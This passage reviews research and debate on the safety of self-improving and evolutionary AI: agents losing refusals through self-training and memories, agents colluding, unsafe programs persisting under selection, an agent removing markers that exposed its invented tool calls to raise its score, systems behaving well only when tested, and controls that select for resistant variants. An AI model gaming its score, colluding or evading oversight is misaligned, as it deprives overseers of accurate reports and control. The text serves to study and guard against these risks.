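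The tool results are weaker evidence about self-improvement because Shao and colleagues did not measure the same tasks without a reused tool. The results show that the agents handled tools unsafely, but not that reuse made the agents less safe. Averaged over the eight models, the tool was faulty in 34.5 percent of the tasks, and in another 31 percent the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. In a separate test, they hid malicious code in popular open-source projects and had agents turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3 percent of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69 percent.

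Simple instructions helped the coding agent less. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent. Extra safety training after self-training also recovered only part of the loss.

### Drift after deployment

An agent can also drift because its surroundings reward different behaviour than its training did. Han, Xiong and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025, revised February 2026) by giving agents a record of their earlier choices and rewards at the start of each round. Their weights didn't change during these rounds.

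In one experiment, agents could solve mathematics problems directly at a cost of 0.2 units or with a coding tool at a cost of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth using if it raises the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or by more than 10 on a hard one. Skipping the tool is usually right on easy problems, but the agents carried the habit over to hard ones.

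One version of Qwen3-4B, a small model, had received extra training in using the tool through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Over five rounds of easy problems, its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3 to 17.2 percent, and its accuracy on them from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. The accuracy of the version without this training fell from 54.8 to 50.3 percent, so by the end the extra training no longer helped. The decline was uneven, and the accuracy of another model, GPT-4.1-mini, partly recovered after the second round. The experiment had no comparison group with an equally long but irrelevant history, so a longer prompt may have caused some of the decline.

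A second experiment put eight agents in a game where they could collude. If at least t agents colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent; otherwise each colluder lost 20 percent. Agents who stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore raised an agent's expected capital only if the collusion was more likely than not to succeed. When t was 4, training against collusion lowered the initial collusion rate (with GRPO, from 76.8 to 35.7 percent), but the rate climbed again after the agents saw others collude successfully. When t was 6 or 8, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero.

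Experience can therefore strengthen or weaken a rule, depending on whether agents benefit from breaking it. Han and colleagues conclude that current training offers limited protection, but their third experiment is more encouraging. Agents in two opposing groups bargained over a number for six rounds. Those trained to stick to their side's position kept doing so, while untrained agents violated this rule increasingly often.

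### Why known failures persist

A developer who discovers an unsafe agent can replace it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why an automated system might keep running an unsafe program even after tests have exposed the fault and the system already has a safe program.

The experiments used programs that had to check permission before actions such as writing a file or using a tool on someone's behalf. Each check added a penalty. A language model, called the editor, repeatedly rewrote the program to lower the penalty while obeying all the rules. Each run began with a correct program, called the founder. In each generation the editor wrote two new versions to compete with the current one, and the system normally kept whichever version passed the tests with the lowest penalty. A separate log recorded every action. A program had to complete permitted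 work to count as fully correct, so it couldn't do well by refusing everything.

Suppose the first agent checks that it has permission before every action. A more efficient rewrite stores the result and checks again only when the permission's version number changes. It passes every test. Later, the service introduces delegated permissions, which depend on someone else's permission. The same code is now unsafe because cancelling the original permission doesn't change the delegated one's version number, so the agent keeps acting without permission.

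The team introduced changes of this kind after four generations in 72 histories, using three editors. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to miss permitted work instead. Qwen3 Coder's programs and all the founders remained correct.

The team then compared rules for which programs the system could choose to edit or run. For both choices, the system could either use the test results stored in its archive or test the programs again.

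| Choosing what to edit | Choosing what to run | Unsafe at the end, out of 72 | Fully correct, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored results | Stored results | 22 | 32 |
| New tests | Stored results | 22 | 32 |
| Stored results | New tests | 0 | 72 |
| New tests | New tests | 0 | 72 |

Retesting the versions that run accounted for the improvement on these tests. In the first generation after the change, the systems being compared had the same parents and the same new versions, so the improvement came from choosing which versions to run, not from better editing.

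The same thing happened with existing search software. The team used OpenEvolve, the open system modelled on AlphaEvolve, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and calculating scores. In 22 of 48 histories, the same unsafe program stayed selected through 100 edits because of its stored score, even though each archive contained a correct alternative. In one case, the program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but would have scored zero on the new tests. Correct programs from edits 9 and 13 were already in the archive.

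The program from edit 13 was selected as soon as the scores were updated, before the editor had written anything new. After 60 edits, updating reduced the number of unsafe programs across the 48 histories from 22 to none on the original tests, and from 25 to 3 on independent tests with new combinations of events. One of those three programs stored a separate decision for each request but only one shared version number, so checking one request could make an outdated decision about another look current.

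Failures can also persist when the rules haven't changed. If the current program and both new versions fail the tests, a simple system keeps the current program because neither new version has passed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared this with falling back to the founder, using the same failed programs, new versions and test results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each worked on 42 failed programs, and both new versions also failed in 6 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all of these cases, keeping the current program left it unsafe, while falling back to the founder restored safety.

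That result follows almost directly from the rules. A longer follow-up better shows how much the problem matters. Of 198 histories, 45 were still running an unsafe program at some point after full testing began, always the same code that had already failed. The frequency depends heavily on the editor, since Qwen3 Coder accounted for 345 of the 346 unsafe generations. All the affected histories came from only nine starting points.

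### What let agents recover

A system also has to choose which program the editor should try to repair. The team took 42 failed programs that three editors had produced in earlier runs and gave those editors either the failed code or the founder, with the same tests and feedback. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when the editors worked from failed code, compared with one when they worked from the founder. The founder still contains the check that the failed programs lack, which probably makes the task easier.

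For stronger editors, it hardly mattered whether they started from the failed code or the founder. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted all 42 repairs, and between them left one unsafe program when working from failed code and none when working from the founder. They didn't always succeed immediately, but running the founder during the repairs kept every generation correct.

The founder can't serve as a fallback if a rule change makes it unsafe too. In 24 further histories, the team added a requirement that no stored program met. Pausing prevented unsafe actions until a new version passed, which took one generation in 23 histories and two in the other.

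These precautions reduced the savings but didn't eliminate them. Over 12 generations and 288 histories, ordinary optimisation lowered service costs by 60.9 percent, but only 193 of the 288 final programs were fully correct. Returning to a stored program that passed the current tests saved 43.5 percent, and all 288 final programs were correct. The cost of testing exceeded the savings when each version handled only one batch of work. At 100 batches per version, the total cost, including testing, was about 65 percent of the founder's.

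### Telling the causes apart

An agent that rewrites itself may become less safe because it has forgotten its earlier training, because it descends from versions that scored highly by cutting corners, or because it reuses an unsafe tool or lesson. Comparing its safety before and after the changes can't show which of these is the cause, because safety falls in all three cases.

Forgetting, in the strict sense, happens when new training changes a model's weights and damages something the model had learned before. The self-training results from Shao and colleagues fit this explanation. Safety fell gradually, sometimes without any explicitly harmful training data, and a computer-using agent lost its earlier caution about phishing websites. But self-training also rewards finishing tasks, which may directly discourage refusals. A fairer test would be to train another copy of the model for just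 as long without that reward, then compare its safety and older skills with those of the self-trained model.

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) uses "forgetting" more broadly, for any loss of old skills when an agent changes its workflow, skills, memory or model. It treats loss of safety separately. Even a sudden loss of skills may have another cause. *SEAGym* (2026) reran saved versions of an agent on 80 earlier tasks and found that one version had collapsed mainly because an update broke the required order of messages. A later version solved some of the affected tasks again.

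Freezing an agent's weights rules out forgetting in the strict sense. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the weights frozen and gave agents memories of harmless tasks only. On a set of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37 to 51 percent. When the researchers replaced the memories with ordinary instructions of the same length, the rate was 38 percent. The other models they tested this way showed a similar pattern, so the content of the memories must have caused most of the increase. The memories described how to complete tasks but not when to stop. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but also made them refuse harmless requests.

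Zhang, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of selection in their archives by keeping the candidates the same and changing only how the system ranked them, which makes their evidence about persistence very strong. Their evidence about what makes programs unsafe in the first place is weaker. In the consent tasks, where a program needed a user's agreement, 60 of 61 changes from safe to unsafe behaviour came with a lower cost, which suggests that selection for low cost was responsible. But when the team varied the instructions and the ranking separately, it found no statistically reliable difference in final safety. Qwen3 Coder's programs became unsafe in all six trials even when the instructions asked only for clearer code and the ranking ignored cost.

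To find out whether an agent's stored tool causes harm, researchers would need to run the same second task with that tool, with a tool known to be safe and with no stored tool. If harm occurred only with the agent's old tool, the tool would be the cause. If the agent also misused the safe tool, checking tools before storing them wouldn't be enough.

### Short runs and changing models

These experiments were short. The memory test by Shao and colleagues had three rounds, the mathematics test by Han and colleagues had five, and the longest histories in the permission study had 100 edits. The original Darwin Gödel Machine ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and many of the safety tests used GPT-4o or small open models, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

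Newer models won't necessarily be safer in every respect. GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the programs that became unsafe when the permission rules changed. But in the 12-generation follow-up, where the rules stayed fixed, all 792 of its selected programs were correct. Qwen3 Coder did well when the rules changed and badly in the follow-up. A model that is better at finding savings may also rely on more assumptions that a later change can break.

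The benchmarks are limited too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues think SWE-bench was probably in the training data of the models they used. The permission tasks were artificial, with a correct founder, clear rules and reliable tests, which a real organisation can't assume it has. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues optimised agents for airline and retail customer service, they found no increase in unauthorised actions. In the version optimised most directly for efficiency, 16 of 168 test responses included such actions at the start, and 14 of 168 did after six generations.

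The editor also stayed the same throughout the permission study. A fully self-modifying agent could damage its own ability to make repairs, or weaken the tests that decide which version runs.

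## Theoretical arguments about the risk of open-ended search

Nobody has run a long search with powerful self-modifying agents and a loose goal, so the arguments about what would happen are mostly theoretical. Ecoffet and colleagues explain why an open-ended search should be harder to steer than an ordinary one. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have since debated whether selection would make AI systems selfish, and how soon.

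### Three sets of incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish agent incentives from the experimenter's ideal objective and the explicit incentives that the algorithm applies. Agent incentives are the aims that an evolved agent in effect pursues if it can itself learn. For example, biological evolution selects for survival and reproduction, but hunger makes an animal want food, which was a good enough substitute while food was scarce. The same desire can harm people who have plenty. Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

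In a search with a fixed goal, the explicit incentives usually translate the ideal objective directly. For example, an engineer can train an accurate image classifier by rewarding accuracy. But if the aim is for an open-ended search to produce general intelligence, the engineer can't reward intelligence directly, because the early candidates have none and nobody knows which of them will lead to it. The explicit incentive is then a guess about which conditions will eventually produce intelligence, such as competition to survive. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this engineer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products. Competition to survive may favour intelligence in some circumstances, but in Tierra it favoured short programs that used their neighbours' code.

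The agents' incentives can depart from the explicit incentives when conditions change. An engineer with a fixed goal can try to keep the training conditions close to the conditions of use. An open-ended search keeps creating new conditions, partly because the agents are often part of one another's environment, so they repeatedly meet situations that did not shape their aims. But varied conditions may also produce aims that work in more situations. Ecoffet and colleagues do not measure either gap, and they make few confident recommendations because so few people have studied the problem.

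Their evidence comes mostly from attempts to steer living things. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and researchers bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. Interventions in ecosystems have often gone badly. "Killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production, and cane toads released in Australia did great damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. Unlike the breeders, the people behind these interventions could not choose which animals reproduced once they were loose.

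### When divergence may be welcome

Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people's aims differ from evolution's explicit incentives, and that much of what people value depends on this difference. Reason presumably evolved because it helped people survive, but people then used it to question their own desires. They invented contraception, and they pursue justice, art and friendship for their own sake. A society organised entirely around reproduction would eliminate most of this as inefficient. Safety researchers usually treat a difference between the designer's aims and the agent's as a fault, but if the explicit incentives are only a crude means to an end, an agent that outgrows them may be better than one that keeps to them.

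According to the orthogonality thesis, which Ecoffet and colleagues think has fairly strong philosophical support, an agent can be extremely capable and still pursue a trivial aim, so it won't necessarily outgrow that aim. The standard example is a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips even though it understands that this is pointless.

The example of humanity is also less reassuring than it seems, because people judge their own divergence by human values. An engineer who wanted as many human beings as possible would consider contraception a failure. Agents that outgrew the incentives people gave them would judge the result by their own values, so the outcome would be good for people only if those values resembled human ones. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that such a resemblance is more likely if some moral claims are objectively true, because intelligent agents might then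 reach the same conclusions as people by reasoning.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) responds to arguments of this kind that objective moral truth would not be enough, because it would also have to be good for humans and the agents would have to act on it. For instance, a powerful system that wanted to maximise pleasure might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with machines that could feel pleasure using less of both.

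### Why researchers want open-ended search

Hughes and colleagues, who defined open-endedness by novelty and learnability, argue that any superhuman AI would need to be open-ended. A model that learns only from a fixed collection of human writing has no obvious way to keep going beyond what people already know. A superhuman system would have to keep making discoveries that are new to people, and people would need to be able to learn from those discoveries to benefit. Hughes and colleagues think language models make open-ended AI practical, because a model trained on human writing can help judge which new results would interest people. They also consider safety an essential part of the research.

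Ecoffet and colleagues make a related argument from the history of science. For many years it was unclear how much deep neural networks could do, and the field benefited from pursuing several approaches at once. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency controls what they study and what they can tell each other. The free society may invent the technology but also discover new biological weapons, while the controlled one may never succeed. They don't claim to know how to get the benefits of the free society with the safety of the controlled one.

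Even if this case for open-endedness is right, it doesn't require programs that reproduce without supervision. AlphaGo met Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness while its developers controlled every part of its training. A system could therefore keep making discoveries while people decided which versions to copy and which computers those versions could access.

### Selection, tests and controls in numbers

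Some of the risks follow from simple arithmetic. In the reality-gap example, a thousand robots were equally good, so the winner led only because of errors in the simulator. Suppose instead that 1,000 candidates differ in both true quality and error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum, the score, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed values lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.6 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score, and the winner's expected true quality is only about 2.3.

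The search has still found a good candidate, because the average one has a quality of 0. But a longer search widens the gap between score and quality. With a million candidates, the winner scores about 6.9 and has an expected quality of about 3.4. A less accurate score widens the gap even more. If the standard deviation of the error is 2 instead of 1, the best of 1,000 scores about 7.2 and has an expected quality of about 1.4. Inaccurate scores are a particular concern for open-ended search, because its explicit incentives are very indirect measures of what people want. The calculation also assumes that errors are random. If agents can interfere with their own scores, some errors may be far larger than a normal distribution would allow. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine interfered with its score by removing the markers that exposed its invented tool calls.

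Testing the winner separately can correct an inflated score, but it may miss a rare failure. If a system fails each independent test with probability p, the probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3 percent. A system with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

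Estimating a system's failure rate from tests assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the system neither changes afterwards nor behaves differently when tested, and that nobody used the same tests to choose it. Suppose a search produces 1,000 variants, each of which fails 0.3 percent of the time, and each variant takes 1,000 tests. About 50 will pass every test by luck. A rule that keeps only variants with perfect records will keep those 50, although they are no safer than the others. New tests of the survivors would give an unbiased estimate of their failure rate.

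Now suppose that the variants can copy themselves, and that a control removes 90 percent of ordinary variants and 50 percent of resistant ones in each generation. Assume that all survivors leave the same number of copies and that the copies inherit resistance perfectly. In each generation, 50 percent of the resistant variants survive but only 10 percent of the ordinary ones, so the ratio of resistant to ordinary variants grows fivefold. If it starts at one in a million, then after n generations it is

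5^n / 1,000,000.

Resistant variants make up about 28 percent of the population after eight generations and 66 percent after nine. If the control removed 99 percent of ordinary variants but still only half of the resistant ones, the resistant variants would be the majority after four generations.

Resistant variants can make up a growing share of the population even as their number falls. If each survivor leaves only 1.5 copies, both groups shrink and the control eventually succeeds, even though it favours resistance throughout. If each survivor leaves ten copies, the number of ordinary variants stays constant while the number of resistant ones grows fivefold per generation. The outcome also depends on whether the population contains a resistant variant at the start, and a population of 10,000 would have only about a 1 percent chance of containing one. If resistant variants made only a fifth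 as many copies as ordinary ones, resistance would give them no advantage.

The same arithmetic applies to containing engineered microbes. According to *From domination to partnership*, about one cell in 10¹¹ escapes from the best containment circuit tested in a laboratory, so about ten cells in a trillion would escape. Yet in the few large releases of engineered bacteria into the environment, the bacteria declined quickly or merged into existing communities, with no evidence of runaway spread. An organism that escapes still has to compete outside, and the released bacteria competed poorly.

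### Why selection might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, begins with three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems could easily meet all three, because developers build many different systems and base new ones on old ones, and users adopt some more than others.

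He supports this with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies inherit the trait exactly, the equation reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies that an individual leaves, Cov is the covariance, and a bar marks an average. A trait becomes more common if the individuals that have it leave more copies. Suppose that half of a population of AI agents skip a required approval step. If this makes them faster, and users make three copies of them for every two copies of the careful agents, their share rises from 50 to 60 percent in one generation. If users notice the problem and make only one copy for every four copies of the careful agents, their share falls to 20 percent.

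The equation holds in both cases, so AI could meet Lewontin's conditions and become either safer or more dangerous. The outcome depends on what gets a system copied, and Hendrycks argues that competition determines this. A company that tells its agents never to break the law leaves them fewer options than a rival that tells its agents not to get caught. An AI that people can easily switch off is less likely to last than one that has become essential to a business. He also argues that competition has already made developers give up some safety, as they moved from programs with readable rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks whose decisions are much harder to explain.

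Natural selection has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people. Animals that meet repeatedly may help each other because they expect help in return, but people might eventually have nothing to offer a much more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, which biologists expect selection to favour when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the cost to the helper. AI systems would resemble each other much more than they resemble people, so the same mechanism might lead them to favour each other.

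Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that takes over a worker's job can count as selfish. The definition also covers much ordinary competition between products, which makes his conclusion easier to establish but less alarming. The argument for catastrophe also requires that the systems resist control, and the Price equation doesn't show that people would copy such systems rather than others.

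### Who controls copying

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish a breeder setting, where people choose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem setting, where selection arises from an open environment and people lose control. They argue that self-copying in the ecosystem setting reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems, as it did in Tierra.

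In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich had already made a similar distinction in response to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. In biology, an animal population counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and as feral if it escapes that control. Boudry and Friederich argue that today's AI is domesticated by this standard, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself.

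They also think AI development doesn't closely resemble typical natural selection. Living things usually inherit small changes from a few parents, whereas engineers borrow ideas from rival products and replace whole designs at once. Most importantly, engineers can foresee some of the effects of their choices. Boudry and Friederich don't think market competition necessarily cancels this advantage. Aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries, helped by regulation and, in aviation, by customers who wanted safe flights. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, such as loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI could cause harm in many more ways.

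Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding and argued that the distinction between artificial and natural selection matters little in practice, because people who seem to be in charge of selection often choose whatever keeps them competitive. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that when anyone can download and modify a model, thousands of users and companies influence which versions spread. A developer may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then select for the ability to attract attention, and a criminal for the ability to attack computers.

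*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval farmers bred their crops through countless separate decisions, without any central plan. Boudry argues that if people want different things from AI, it is less likely that all systems will evolve in the same dangerous direction. When a criminal breeds an AI for attacks, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions rather than from blind evolution.

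This defends the distinction but offers little reassurance about safety. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed AI to be lethal. The distinction matters more for the choice of remedy, because a government can regulate or prosecute a breeder. There are also cases in between, which Darwin called unconscious selection, where people decide what to copy without intending the long-term result. For example, an army that copied the software of whichever drones returned would control every copy and still end up with overcautious drones.

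### Whether intelligence makes breeding harder

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals fails because developers select AI for cognitive ability. People can control animals because they have more of this ability, and farmers mostly selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect that control. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* says that selecting AI for intelligence will make it more able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape control. It adds that a population doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to be dangerous, since even the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

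Boudry objects that ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is a good counterexample to the claim that any increase in ability makes a system rebellious. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board, and selection for chess never rewards anything that would affect control. An agent that edits software has many more opportunities to affect control, and the one that removed the markers did so because this raised its score, not because it wished to dominate.

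Hendrycks argues that an AI agent that could recognise a test might behave well only until it passed. He compares this to the emissions scandal at Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly during official tests and polluted more on the road. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. For evolution to explain the selfishness, it would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich have seen no convincing reason to expect that.

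Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to copy slowly only when tested, are a small example of such a build-up. The programs were not selfish in any ordinary sense, but selection produced behaviour in them that worked like deception. Ofria eventually noticed and responded, as Boudry and Friederich would predict, but his system was simple enough for him to find the cause.

Boudry's letter to PNAS appeared in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even careful breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour. Behavioural tests can miss rare, catastrophic failures, as the 3/n limit shows. They also argue that deception gives an AI influence over people, which it could use to gain further abilities, including reproduction with variation.

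In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged animals by what they could see, for thousands of years, without understanding genetics. This shows that people can breed useful things they don't understand, but not that they can reduce the rate of rare failures to almost nothing. That rate matters more for AI, because every copy of a model has the same rare fault, whereas a vicious puppy can injure only a few people before someone stops it.

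Boudry argues that language models produce only the appearance of deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings leaves more offspring because the markings work, whereas a deployed model doesn't spread by deceiving anyone. Language models write deceptive text because they learned from people who sometimes deceive, and developers who find such text retrain the models. Boudry accepts that the appearance alone can be worrying.

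Boudry's argument is weaker when users' approval influences which systems survive. Hendrycks points out that an AI can spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful, and Boudry says that the pressure for obedient, helpful models has made them sycophantic. Sycophancy is a mild example of breeders selecting for a trait they would not have chosen deliberately. Retraining removes only the deception that developers detect. Whether undetected deception becomes more common depends on how much of it the tests miss, and neither side has a measurement of that.

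### How near the ecosystem setting is

The two sides partly agree. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an earlier version of Boudry's response to the PNAS paper, shares that paper's complaint that the debate about AI risk pays too much attention to human-level intelligence and too little to evolution. Boudry and Friederich also accept that intelligent AI systems that reproduced and competed without supervision could be a grave danger. According to Müller and colleagues, Boudry objects in his letter that they overstated how close that danger is.

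The Darwin Gödel Machine is one test of the disagreement. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider such systems a step towards the ecosystem setting, because the agents improve their own ability to write code. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks that largely determined which agents had offspring. He is right that this was a breeder setting, but a similar system might move out of it without any new invention if someone connected it to the internet and let it copy whichever agents earned the most money.

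Müller and colleagues also point out that current models have copied themselves in experiments, though they say that this was not a result of evolution. Hintze's replicators had inherited variation as well, but lived in a closed environment. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think that the distinction between the two settings will be hard to use until people can measure it. They propose checking five things:

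- whether a system can copy itself or start new instances without people;
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist;
- whether it has a way to produce variation, such as rewriting its own code;
- whether something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark or a market;
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud computers or other outside resources.

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly had persistent changes, variation and selection. But a fixed program chose which agents to copy, and the experiment gave the agents no independent supply of computers. A single judgement about whether AI is "near" the ecosystem setting hides the difference between the conditions that were met and the two that were not. Progress on those two could come from more capable models, or simply from people granting agents more access.

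The original PNAS paper asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry answered that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have always bred AI. Müller and colleagues say he misread the comparison, which was meant to show that people had known the possible routes for new animal diseases before the pandemic and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone had known all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble. If he is right, the comparison is weaker, but it is also harder to be confident that the danger is distant.

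Müller and colleagues argue that the timing matters less than the stakes. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want governments to plan for the worst because experts disagree and the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm. He blames it for delays to nuclear power that led to more deaths from air pollution, and for pauses in the use of a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused.

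His examples are a reason to compare the costs and benefits of each measure, and the wording that Müller and colleagues quote already limits the principle to cost-effective measures. Both sides support the most direct measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. They differ more over how urgently to restrict research that has not reached that point.

They also disagree about what would happen if some systems escaped. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare imperfect controls to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria, and warn that efficient self-copying systems would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate and that attempts to remove it would select for resistance. But he expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, like the decades-long contest between computer viruses and security software.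 He adds that people would have domesticated AI to help them.

The record of computer viruses is weaker evidence than Boudry suggests. He and Friederich note that most computer viruses don't mutate, so security companies have mainly been competing with the people who write them. A population that produced its own variants could adapt without waiting for a programmer. Boudry also observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. AI systems currently depend on people much as parasites depend on their hosts, because people run the power stations and chip factories. Hendrycks expects this dependence to decline as AI takes over more of the work.

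## Proposals for containing and evaluating evolutionary search

No population of physical robots can yet evolve without people, but *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) describes three risks that could arise if one did. Multiplication means that robots reproduce until they use up space, energy or raw materials. Maladaptation is specification gaming with physical consequences, such as robots that take houses apart for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. Domination means that robots become better than people at making decisions and gradually arrange people's lives for them, perhaps with good results but with less human autonomy. Multiplication and maladaptation wouldn't require human-level intelligence, since ants and wasps achieve a great deal through numbers and cooperation.

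| Measure | What it should prevent | Cost to the search | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a central facility can build robots, and it has a switch that stops production | Uncontrolled growth in numbers | Evolution can't go faster than the facility | Present experiments build robots centrally, mainly because robots can't build each other |
| Simulations predict how the population will develop | Harmful traits that appear generations later | Computation and constant data collection | Proposed; realistic models are beyond reach for now |
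| Robots have built-in values, which the facility checks in every newborn robot | Robots that pursue aims dangerous to people | Some of the design can't vary, and the facility rejects some robots | Proposed |
| Every robot carries a data recorder, like an aircraft's | Behaviour that people can't monitor | Extra weight, power and storage | Proposed for evolving robots |

The central facility is the strongest of these measures because it limits how fast the population can grow. If ten robots each built one copy of themselves a week, and the copies did the same, there would be about ten million robots after 20 weeks. A facility that made ten a day would add only 1,400 in that time, and people could stop it on any day.

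The facility could also inspect each genotype before building the robot and destroy any that seemed unsafe. The software in the Zurich and Cambridge experiments already rejected some genotypes, but it checked whether the arm could build the robot, not whether the robot would be safe. A safety check would be much harder because, as with Thompson's circuits, the genotype alone might not reveal how the robot would behave. The facility would probably have to test finished robots as well.

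Eiben and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of measures would be enough, because the robots could evolve in ways that make the measures ineffective. They think robots are very unlikely to find a way to reproduce outside the facility, and suggest guarding against it by making every robot depend on an ingredient that people supply. They think robots are more likely to stop sharing their data. Selection could favour this without any robot intending it. If operators removed every robot whose data looked dangerous, dangerous robots with broken transmitters would survive more often than those with working ones. Mutation could also remove built-in values, so the facility would have to check them in every generation.

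Evolved robots could also gain an advantage by appealing to people. A robot with big eyes or pleasant sounds might receive extra energy or permission to reproduce, and its operators might hesitate to use the stop switch. Some people might regard the whole population as a form of life that deserves protection. A data recorder can't solve this problem, but it might help if the people who worked with the robots every day didn't decide which ones reproduced.

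### Responsibility for a process

Eiben and colleagues call this work "second order engineering", because people design an evolutionary system and that system designs the robots. If a robot evolved over fifty generations injures someone, no engineer chose the feature that caused the injury. This may create a responsibility gap, where there is a serious risk of harm but no obvious person to answer for it.

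To fill the gap, Eiben and colleagues use an account of human control by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions. The system must behave in line with human interests, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands both how the system works and its moral significance. A central facility would help people monitor whether the first condition is met. Eiben and colleagues accept that the second isn't met, because nobody yet understands well enough how such an evolutionary process unfolds.

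The facility could also narrow the gap by requiring somebody there to approve each robot's release. That person could be responsible for the release even if nobody was responsible for the mutation. This works only if the person has time to examine the robots, which an inspector who had to approve a thousand a day would not have.

### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox is the software counterpart of the closed facility. It restricts what a program can reach on the computer that runs it. When the program tries to open a file, contact another computer or start another program, the sandbox allows or refuses the request.

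Hintze restricted the self-replicating language models because each replicator ran code that nobody had inspected. A replicator had no network access and couldn't start other processes. It could write only to its own directory and couldn't read other replicators' directories. These rules protected both the host computer and the experiment. Without them, an offspring might have copied its parent's finished model file, and exact copies can't evolve.

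These restrictions hindered Hintze's search very little, since a replicator needed only its genome and some computing time. They would hinder a search more if its candidates had to use websites or laboratory equipment. The experimenter would have to build imitations of these, and the candidates could exploit faults in the imitations.

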